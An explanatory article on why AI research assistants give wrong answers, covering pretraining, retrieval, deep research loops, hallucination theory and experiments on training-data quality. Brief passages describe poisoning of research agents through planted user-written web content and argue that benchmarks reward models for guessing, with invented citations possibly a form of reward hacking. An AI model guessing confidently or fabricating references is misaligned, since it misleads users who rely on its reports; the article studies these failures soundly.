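# The reliability of AI research assistants: source quality, planted falsehoods and the checking of answers

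## How an AI research assistant answers a question

An AI research assistant is software that answers research questions in prose, usually with links to its sources. It runs on a language model, a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word is. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (from Google) and Claude (from Anthropic) can all be used as research assistants. They answer some questions within seconds, after a quick web search. For harder questions they have a slower mode, the deep research agent, which searches and reads over many steps and then writes a cited report.

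An AI research assistant draws on two sources of text, and either can introduce errors into its answers. The first is the text that the developer used to train the model, which survives only as a pattern in the model's weights, the numbers inside it. The second is the text that the system fetches while it answers.

In an invented example, the town of Harrow Falls replaced its lead water pipes, and someone asks an assistant whether this lowered the level of lead in children's blood. In 2017 the town's health department reported that the average level had fallen by 18%. A year later it found a laboratory error and corrected the figure to 11%. In 2019 a university team found nearly the same fall in neighbouring towns that had kept their old pipes. A company that sells pipes advertises a fall of 40% on its website.

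### What the model learns in training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers a huge body of text, the corpus, and adjusts the weights over and over so that the model gets better at predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the aim is to find weights $\theta$ that make

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

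as large as possible. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), this is also the main phase in which a model acquires knowledge, and a factual question then becomes one more prediction: the probability of an answer, given the question. Truth has no term in the formula. A false sentence in the corpus enters the sum in the same way as a true one.

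Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. That is more than any team of people could read. The text comes from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own web crawler, licensed collections, printed texts, chats that users agreed to share, and the output of other models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, also describes cleaning the data by removing duplicates and running classifiers, which are programs that sort documents into kinds.

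After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, post-training, people pick the better of its answers or another program grades them, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Post-training seems to be a poor way to add facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research suggesting that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, may mostly teach a model to bring out what it learned in pretraining. Adding new facts this way is slow and can cause hallucinations, which are plausible false statements with no source behind them.

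Researchers only partly understand where a model stores facts. According to the same review, they are mainly in the MLP layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that factual knowledge is spread over billions of parameters, or weights, which makes any single fact hard to inspect, verify or update. The knowledge can also be one-directional, in that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A".

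*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found, across six saved stages of a model's pretraining, that the number of times a fact occurs in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. The model in *LMEnt* (2025) kept both learning and forgetting facts as training proceeded, so a fact learned early may later be lost.

If someone asks a model with no web search the Harrow Falls question, the model has at most a few mentions of the town in its training data to draw on. If many websites copied the company's 40%, the model probably learned that figure. If the training data ends before 2018, it cannot include the correction. Even if the model learned no figure, it can still produce one, because a percentage is likely to come next in that kind of sentence.

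### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching documents when the user asks a question and giving them to the model. The system starts by turning the question into search queries. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a question about new cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After the first results come in, ChatGPT may send a narrower query about a single compound.

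The next step is ranking. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the typical method for a closed collection of documents. The system converts the query and every passage into vectors, lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning, and returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the query's. This measures relevance, so the pipe company's page, which is about lead, children and Harrow Falls, may score as well as the health department's report. Web search engines weigh other signals too, and OpenAI mentions "multiple factors" without listing them.

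The system then copies the best passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. A search often returns only a title, an address and a snippet for each result, so the system must fetch the full page separately. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) writes the outcome as $r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$, where $r$ is the finished report, $q$ the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the pool of fetched evidence and $\theta$ the model's weights. Retrieval adds to what the model learned in training but doesn't replace it, so the model can fill gaps in the passages from training without the report showing where it did so.

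The last step is adding citations. When a Gemini model uses web search, Google returns the answer with a record that links each passage, by character position, to one or more web pages. In Google's example, the sentence reporting that Spain won the Euro 2024 football final links to one news site, and the next sentence links to that site and to UEFA's. The record identifies the page the system associates with a sentence, but the page may not support the sentence, and OpenAI advises users to open the source and check.

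A single round of retrieval can make answers less accurate. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe an assistant they built to answer from a research group's own collection of papers. They tested it on 199 questions about the scientific literature. With three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8), putting a fixed set of top passages into the prompt gave lower accuracy than no retrieval. Letting the model search and read repeatedly raised accuracy from 38.7% without retrieval to 87.4%.

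### The deep research loop

Deep research agents take this repetition much further. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system, as of 2025, in which a lead agent plans the research and creates several subagents. Each subagent searches one part of the question and sends back condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether to continue. Once it stops, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find where the citations belong. In ChatGPT, the user can edit the plan before the search begins, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

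Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, put the loop in general terms. At each step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$: plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise. The action yields an output $o_t$, and the agent updates its research state, which holds the plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate notes:

$$s_t = \mathcal{U}(s_{t-1}, a_t, o_t).$$

The agent writes the report from the final state. A false statement that enters the state at step 5 is part of the input to every later step unless something removes it. If the agent wrongly notes early on that lead fell by 40%, it may then look for reasons why the drop was so large. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that early errors can grow throughout the research process, especially when a system does not keep track of where its evidence came from.

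The loop also discards most of the papers it finds. A deep research run in Munin retrieves about 100 candidate papers, screens their abstracts, reads 25 to 30 in full, takes notes, and then writes an outline and the sections, all in about 35 calls to the model. Keeping a useless paper wastes one read, but discarding a good one is worse because nothing in the answer shows the user that the paper exists. The loop could easily discard the 2019 study of Harrow Falls's neighbours if the abstract never names Harrow Falls.

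Material that passes the screening is then reworded several times, from quotation to note to section to finished report, and Fischer and colleagues treat each rewording as a point where meaning can be lost. For example, "The average level fell by 18% after the town replaced its pipes" can easily become "new pipes cut lead by 18%", which is a claim about cause. To limit such errors, Munin stores each note with its value, unit, supporting quotation and reference, so that a program can compare 18% with 11% and flag the conflict. Even so, in about 9% of the cases where Munin's reading agent gave an answer, it had quoted a real sentence but misread it.

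Some of a report's content may not come from a search. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces mistakes in these reports to their origin, examines a system whose report writer works from the subagents' one-page notes, a registry of verified sources, and the planner's own text. The planner's text usually has no citations, so a claim the planner generated from its training can end up in a report that appears to rest entirely on search.

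### Two routes for a falsehood

False information that enters through training data is slow to take effect and hard to remove. A crawler has to collect the false page, the page has to survive filtering and influence the model's weights, and the developer has to release the new model. The page can then affect answers for every user, without a link that anyone could check. Taking the page down does not change a model that has already learned from it.

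Retrieval lets an assistant use a page published the same day. The reader has a link to the page, and if the page is wrong, it stops doing harm once its owner corrects it and search engines pick up the change. But anyone can contribute to much of what assistants retrieve. Zhang and colleagues found that, across 176 questions, sites with user-written content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the pages that three open research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) retrieved. Assistants also retrieve poor sources that nobody planted. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose content farms, sites that churn out pages to rank high in search engines, over academic papers and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped.

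The same web page can influence answers through both search and training. The pipe company's 40% figure might come up in today's search and also be in the training data for next year's model. If that model then retrieved the page, the page would seem to confirm what the model already tends to produce.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call an answer reliable may mean that the work it cites exists, that the work supports the answer's claim, that the claim is true, or that the answer is balanced. The Harrow Falls question shows how an answer can meet one of these standards but not another.

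| Answer | Citation | Work exists | Supports the claim | Claim is true | Answer is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead fell by 40% | A "2016 town survey" that nobody carried out | No | No | No | No |
| Lead fell by 40% | The 2017 report | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lead fell by 18% | The 2017 report | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lead fell by 11% | The 2018 correction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lead fell by 11%, and by nearly as much in towns with old pipes | The 2018 correction and the 2019 study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

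However, an answer can fail an earlier test and still pass a later one. An assistant that gave the correct 11% but attached an invented reference would fail the test of whether the reference exists, yet still be right about the lead.

A reference's existence is the easiest of the four to check. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential details, such as title, authors, venue and year, and treats formatting errors separately. However, an assistant may produce an identifier that leads to a real but wrong paper, and then read and quote that paper accurately. Fischer and colleagues consider this worse than a dead link, because no automatic check in their system would detect it.

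A source supports a claim only if it entails the claim, a requirement that *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) calls provenance soundness. A working link is not enough. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited answers by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 to biomedical questions and found that between 11% and 16% of the references to real papers, depending on which model judged them, did not support the claim beside them.

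It is easy to confuse whether a claim is true with whether its source supports it, and developers' terms can add to the confusion. In the rubric that Anthropic used to grade its research agents, "factual accuracy" means that claims match their sources. An answer that cited the health department's 2017 report for a fall of 18% would score well on that criterion despite being wrong. The rubric scores source quality separately, which catches some of these cases, but a health department's report is a good source by most standards. Only someone who looked beyond the report would find the correction.

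Checking each sentence of an answer can't establish whether the answer is balanced, because balance depends on what the answer leaves out. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures balance separately from citation support. It asks assistants debate questions and records how often their answers take one side. GPT-5 in its deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of these questions.

### Misinformation, disinformation, data poisoning and hallucination

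Suppose the assistant answers that lead in Harrow Falls fell by 40%. Several quite different histories could lie behind that sentence.

If a local newspaper misprinted the figure, the error is misinformation, which is any false or misleading content, whatever its author intended. If the pipe company knew the real figure and published 40% anyway to sell pipes, its page is disinformation, which is deliberate misinformation. In that case, the company meant to mislead human readers, and the assistant picked up the figure incidentally.

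Data poisoning is the adding of documents to training data in order to change what a model will later produce. It differs from disinformation in its purpose, though one document can serve both purposes. Zhang and colleagues also use "poisoning" for attacks that add text to a page that assistants retrieve, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zhu and colleagues set out to study misleading material that agents may come across on the open web without an active attack.

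It is also possible that no document contains the 40% figure. In that case, the model generated it because a number of about that size fitted the sentence, which makes it a hallucination. Removing false pages from the web or the corpus would not remove this error, because it did not come from a page.

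## Theory: why models trained on text make factual errors

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for being correct, and this leads to factual errors in two ways. The model can repeat a falsehood that is common in its training text, or make up an answer where that text has too little to learn from. The second kind of error would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true.

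### When the sources disagree

Suppose that 100 pages in the corpus say how far lead fell in Harrow Falls. Seventy copied the pipe company's 40%, and thirty give the correct 11%. If the model gives probability $q$ to "40%" and $1-q$ to "11%", these pages add

$$70 \log q + 30 \log (1-q)$$

to the sum that training tries to make as large as possible. The best value is $q = 0.7$. A model that picks its answers at random according to these probabilities will answer 40% seven times out of ten, and a model that always picks the likeliest answer will say 40% every time.

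However, the model can also learn which kinds of page say what. Say that 80 of the pages are commercial, of which 68 give the false figure, and 20 are official reports or journal articles, of which only 2 do. The best probability for "40%" is then 0.85 in commercial text and 0.10 in official text. If the prompt makes official text likely with probability $w$, the probability of the false answer is

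$$0.85\,(1-w) + 0.10\,w.$$

With $w = 0.2$, the official pages' share of the corpus, this is 0.7 again. If the question is worded as an epidemiologist would word it and $w$ rises to 0.9, the value drops to 0.175, even though the corpus is the same.

The effect of false pages also depends on whether they agree with each other. If the 70 wrong pages gave 35 different figures, two pages each, every wrong figure would have a probability of 0.02 and the correct figure, 11%, would have 0.30. A model that picks the most likely answer would then be right, although most of the pages are wrong. True reports tend to agree because they describe the same event, while independent mistakes tend to differ, but copies of one mistake also agree with each other.

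### Do models learn what truthful text has in common?

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models learn what truthful sources have in common as well as what each source says. Truthful sources on different subjects may share features, such as a formal style, and a model could use these features to group the sources into a "truthful persona". It could then infer from the prompt whether that persona applies and answer accordingly, even on a subject that a given source did not cover in the training data.

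To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, a small model from 2023, on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to other questions from the set, about unrelated facts, rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it. The gain may come partly from the test itself, because "no" is often the correct answer. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

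Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors, who used either the right or the wrong meaning of each arithmetic symbol. When some authors were right about nearly every symbol, and a new author was right about three symbols, the model tended to give right answers for a fourth that this author had not used. It did not do this when each author was right about only some of the symbols. So a model may need sources that are reliable across many subjects before it can learn a general feature of truthful text.

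Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why prediction alone would teach this. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, then judging the text so far helps to predict what comes next. In their artificial data, each example states two facts, which are both correct with probability $\rho$ and both random otherwise. When there are many possible answers, a model that can tell the two cases apart improves its prediction of the second fact by

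$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is a full bit at $\rho = 0.5$ but only 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. Even at 0.99, small models learned to separate true from false examples internally, though only long after they had memorised the facts.

The evidence from real text is thinner. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, not whether it actually happened. A more direct test used Llama 3 8B, which gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower when the question followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. Models learn to continue text with statements that match it in truth or falsehood.

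A sense of truth learned this way depends on what most of the text says. In the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" answer is the most frequent one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what happens when truth and falsehood are equally frequent. He trained models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all possible wrong ones, so that the correct solution could not score higher merely because the errors varied. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

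When the errors in the training data were random, a model with 86 million parameters favored the correct solution over the wrong one 59% of the time. When the errors all followed one false rule, it did so about 49% of the time, and models with up to 3 billion parameters also stayed near 50%. Once the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions by 60 to 40, the wrong solution was likelier in 72% of pairs. The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first step of a solution, where the correct version kept a small lead.

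These are small models trained on artificial problems that contain no clues about who wrote them, so the result does not count against the persona hypothesis. It suggests that without such clues, training gives little protection against a consistent falsehood. Clues about the source can also mislead, since a false document can look like a reliable one. Joshi and colleagues do not know which features their models used, or whether those features are related to truth.

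### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a pretrained model should hallucinate at a certain rate even if every sentence in its training corpus is true. The result covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts, but not systematic facts such as sums, which follow from rules.

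The proof assumes that the model is roughly calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a systematic mismatch between these probabilities and frequencies makes their predictions worse.

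Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's and one each about two little-known people. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, takes the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 2 out of 10, as the chance that the next statement is about someone new. A calibrated model therefore has to leave about 20% of its probability for birthdays that are not in the corpus. Its training data doesn't include the right dates for these, so it spreads that probability over all possible dates, and for each person 364 out of 365 are wrong.

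Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of training documents. The bound assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one fact, and that all the facts are true. It also assumes that the unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, and that the model writes without a prompt.

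This version of the bound is of no use for birthdays. Each right date has 364 wrong ones, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. It is useful only where possible falsehoods outnumber facts by much more than 364 to one.

### Generating answers and recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". They start from a simpler task, in which a program sees a statement and has to decide whether it is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are picked at random from the set of plausible errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. For a model without prompts, they prove that

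$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model generates, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" task, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If a calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test statements, then at least about 20% of what it generates is wrong, provided that possible errors far outnumber valid statements.

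The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Each false statement that the model wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Valid statements that the model wrongly rejects also lead to errors. If they make up 10% of real text, a calibrated model produces rejected statements about 10% of the time. The valid ones among them make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output, so the rest must be false.

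For arbitrary facts, this leads to a new version of the once-seen bound, again with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by $N$, and $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If a model trains on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million people's birthdays appear exactly once, then $s$ is 0.2, $2/W$ is 2/364 or 0.0055, and the last term is 0.0146. If people ask about the same mix of birthdays as in the training data, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18.0% of the questions wrong. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so there is little room to raise the lower bound. With one million examples and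 the same $s$, the lower bound drops to 7.7%.

The bound gives a minimum error rate but doesn't predict the actual rate. When *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to turn the earlier version of the bound into an exact equation, the coefficients varied widely with the model and the data. The bound also applies only to calibrated models. For example, a program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it predicts text very poorly.

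For research assistants, the most important exception may be references. Kalai and Vempala point out that a published paper usually appears in several places, such as indexes and its authors' web pages, so the once-seen bound does not explain why models invent papers. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that when a model has too little room to store all the random facts in its training data, the most efficient use of that room gives high confidence to some false statements too, even with perfect data. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) found in experiments that models of fixed capacity made more errors about facts they had already seen as the number of facts grew.

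### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing always beats abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

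They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering. Web search does not remove the incentive, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

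*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this argument, contending that a language model cannot choose between guessing and holding back because it only ever generates text, and that rewards change only the style of that text. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more or less likely. A more serious objection is that Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much scoring contributes to the errors. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, a model may invent an answer because it cannot recall the fact or because training rewarded it for answering, and their analysis does not separate these causes empirically.

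### False text as an additional cause

All these bounds assume error-free training text. False text is a further cause of errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice. They list this cause as "garbage in, garbage out" but give no formula for it. The earlier Kalai–Vempala framework cannot easily supply one either. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in that framework is any statement that can occur in the source text. If the source text contains the pipe company's 40% figure, a model that repeats it is not hallucinating under that definition.

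The false 40% figure appears on 70 pages, so the once-seen bound does not predict an error about it, but a model trained on those pages will probably repeat it. The theory does not estimate how much false text affects a model's accuracy, so researchers have to measure this by training models on better and worse corpora.

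## Training experiments that vary the quality of the text

Apart from research on deliberately planted documents, experiments on text quality rarely add false statements. They usually make the text worse in other ways, such as diluting the useful facts or adding shallow social media posts. Many also measure general ability, such as answering exam questions, rather than factual accuracy.

### Junk text and stored facts

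Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store and how far junk text reduces that number. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained models similar to GPT-2 on them from scratch. Because they had generated every fact, they could measure how much a model had stored in bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A model stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

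They then cut these biographies to one eighth of the training text and filled the rest with junk. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model rarely saw the same person twice. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge. For a model with 100 million parameters, a 20-fold drop means storing roughly 100,000 biographies instead of two million. Longer training recovered much of the loss. After 300 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored a third as much as after 100 exposures without junk, and after 1,000 exposures it stored about three quarters as much.

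The "junk" biographies were no less accurate than the useful ones, but each of their facts appeared too rarely to be learned. When the junk repeatedly covered only 1,000 people, it did no harm.

When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss shrank from 20-fold to 2-fold, although they did not tell the model what the token meant. They compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and expect that adding domain names to real training documents would help models learn more from the better sites.

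In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of similar biographies and real web text, then measured how many facts the models recalled. A 70-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 320,000 people recalled almost nothing about them when the biographies made up 25% or less of the text, and began to improve only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text and about 80% when they made up 40%. More training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

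Gu and colleagues explain the jump by the model's limited capacity, which training spends wherever it improves prediction most. In simplified form, a bit of capacity is worth spending on the biographies only if

$$r\,p > (1-r)\,|L'(M)|.$$

Here $r$ is the biographies' share of the training text, $p$ is how often a given fact comes up within them, and $L(M)$ is the lowest prediction error that a model with capacity $M$ can reach on the web text. A larger model has less to gain from the web text, so it starts to learn the biographies at a lower $r$. The formula also implies that dropping some of the biographies at random should help models learn the others, because it raises $p$ for them. Models trained this way did memorise more people in total.

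Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. A small model may therefore learn very little from a good source unless other pages repeat its facts.

### Labelling documents by source

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each document's domain name in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests with labels and 55.7% without. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to match the labelled model's score. Labels also helped models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

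Most of the ten tests measure general ability. The score on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, hardly changed (36.1% to 36.3%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

The labels also made the model easier to steer. Putting the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before the prompt raised the model's accuracy on commonsense questions from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. In training, scrambled addresses worked as well as real ones, so the labels seem to help mainly by showing which documents come from the same source.

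It is less clear whether quality labels help. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores did not. Later that year, *Beyond URLs* (2025) reported that finely graded quality scores did speed up training, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. Training with labels can also make models worse at working out the kind of text from a short passage, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial text. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that labelled models did better on tests only when the prompts were long.

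### Learning which sources are reliable

A label would be more useful if the model learned to believe some sources more than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, in two stages. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training text contained questions and answers about these people, along with definitions of the aliases, each starting with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

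The second stage of training used only new definitions, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them. When the model later answered questions about the new aliases, it still relied more on definitions with the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it also appeared in three other models. Among Pythia models, it became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

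The learned trust could also mislead the model. When each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag than on correct definitions with the usually unreliable one. By analogy, a model might absorb the mistaken 18% figure from the Harrow Falls health department more readily than a correct figure from a site that is usually wrong. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that they used only toy data.

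Real documents seldom have such tags, but their style may serve the same purpose. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and then checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. Facts from newspaper-style text were more probable than facts from novel-style text in 64% of comparisons, and more probable than facts from social media posts in 61%. Facts from well-spelled text were more probable than facts from misspelled text in 60%.

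To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed some of the biographies to invented newspapers. One group of newspapers agreed with most of the other text and another group did not. When the two groups later disagreed about new people, the model favoured the group that had agreed with the majority. Because the model had learned to favour features that go with agreement, the researchers could also reverse its preference for newspaper style by giving the novel-style versions nine times as much support.

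### Quality classifiers

Developers use classifiers to pick out the better pages. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection from 2024, shows the usual method. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the large model Llama-3-70B scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The team used these scores to train a much smaller classifier, which then scored the whole collection of 15 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens.

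The other well-known method starts from examples of good text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell such examples from ordinary web pages. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the examples were instructions with answers and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. In that paper's comparison of the two collections, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and on two sets of school science questions, ARC and OpenBookQA. Models trained on the DataComp-LM text did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday common sense.

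These gains reflect a mix of knowledge, reasoning and familiarity with exam-like text. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the MMLU score of one trained on another collection, Matrix, with almost ten times fewer tokens. TruthfulQA more directly tests whether a model repeats falsehoods, but the evidence from it is slight. When Gao and colleagues filtered their text a second time and kept the top 70%, their 1.6-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 37.8%, again in a single run.

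Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what a classifier trained on good examples selects. An ideal classifier of this kind gives page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and on the ordinary web. A page can therefore score well because it is unlike ordinary web text, even if it isn't typical of the good examples. They trained models with 350 million parameters on the selected pages and tested them on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the ARC questions. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy, but with most sets of good examples it eventually made the models worse at predicting those same examples. The best accuracy came from using the ARC-Easy questions themselves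 as the good examples.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score mostly reflects similarity in style or subject. Consistent with this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their scores, even though the rewriting was meant to preserve the information.

Newer classifiers differ in how they define good text. *MiniCPM4* (2025) starts from the idea that the best examples for a classifier are texts that improve a model trained on them. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adds chats with GPT-4 and other AI-written text to its examples of good text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) scores German web pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality. In *propella-1* (2026), Idahl, Droste and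 colleagues replace the single score with 18 properties, including a document's purpose and intended audience. They have released more than three billion such annotations.

*Where Does the Signal Live?* (June 2026) describes a medical version of these scores, in which a page earns points for being medically informative, having usable content with little noise, being specific and dense, having a coherent structure, and offering expert synthesis or practical guidance. Accuracy is not one of the criteria, so a well-written page with a wrong dose could score highly.

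### Low-quality social media posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took four finished chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk posts in two ways. The first definition covered short, very popular posts, which they compared with long posts that nobody had liked or shared. The second covered posts that GPT-4o-mini judged superficial or attention-seeking. Each model was then briefly trained to follow instructions.

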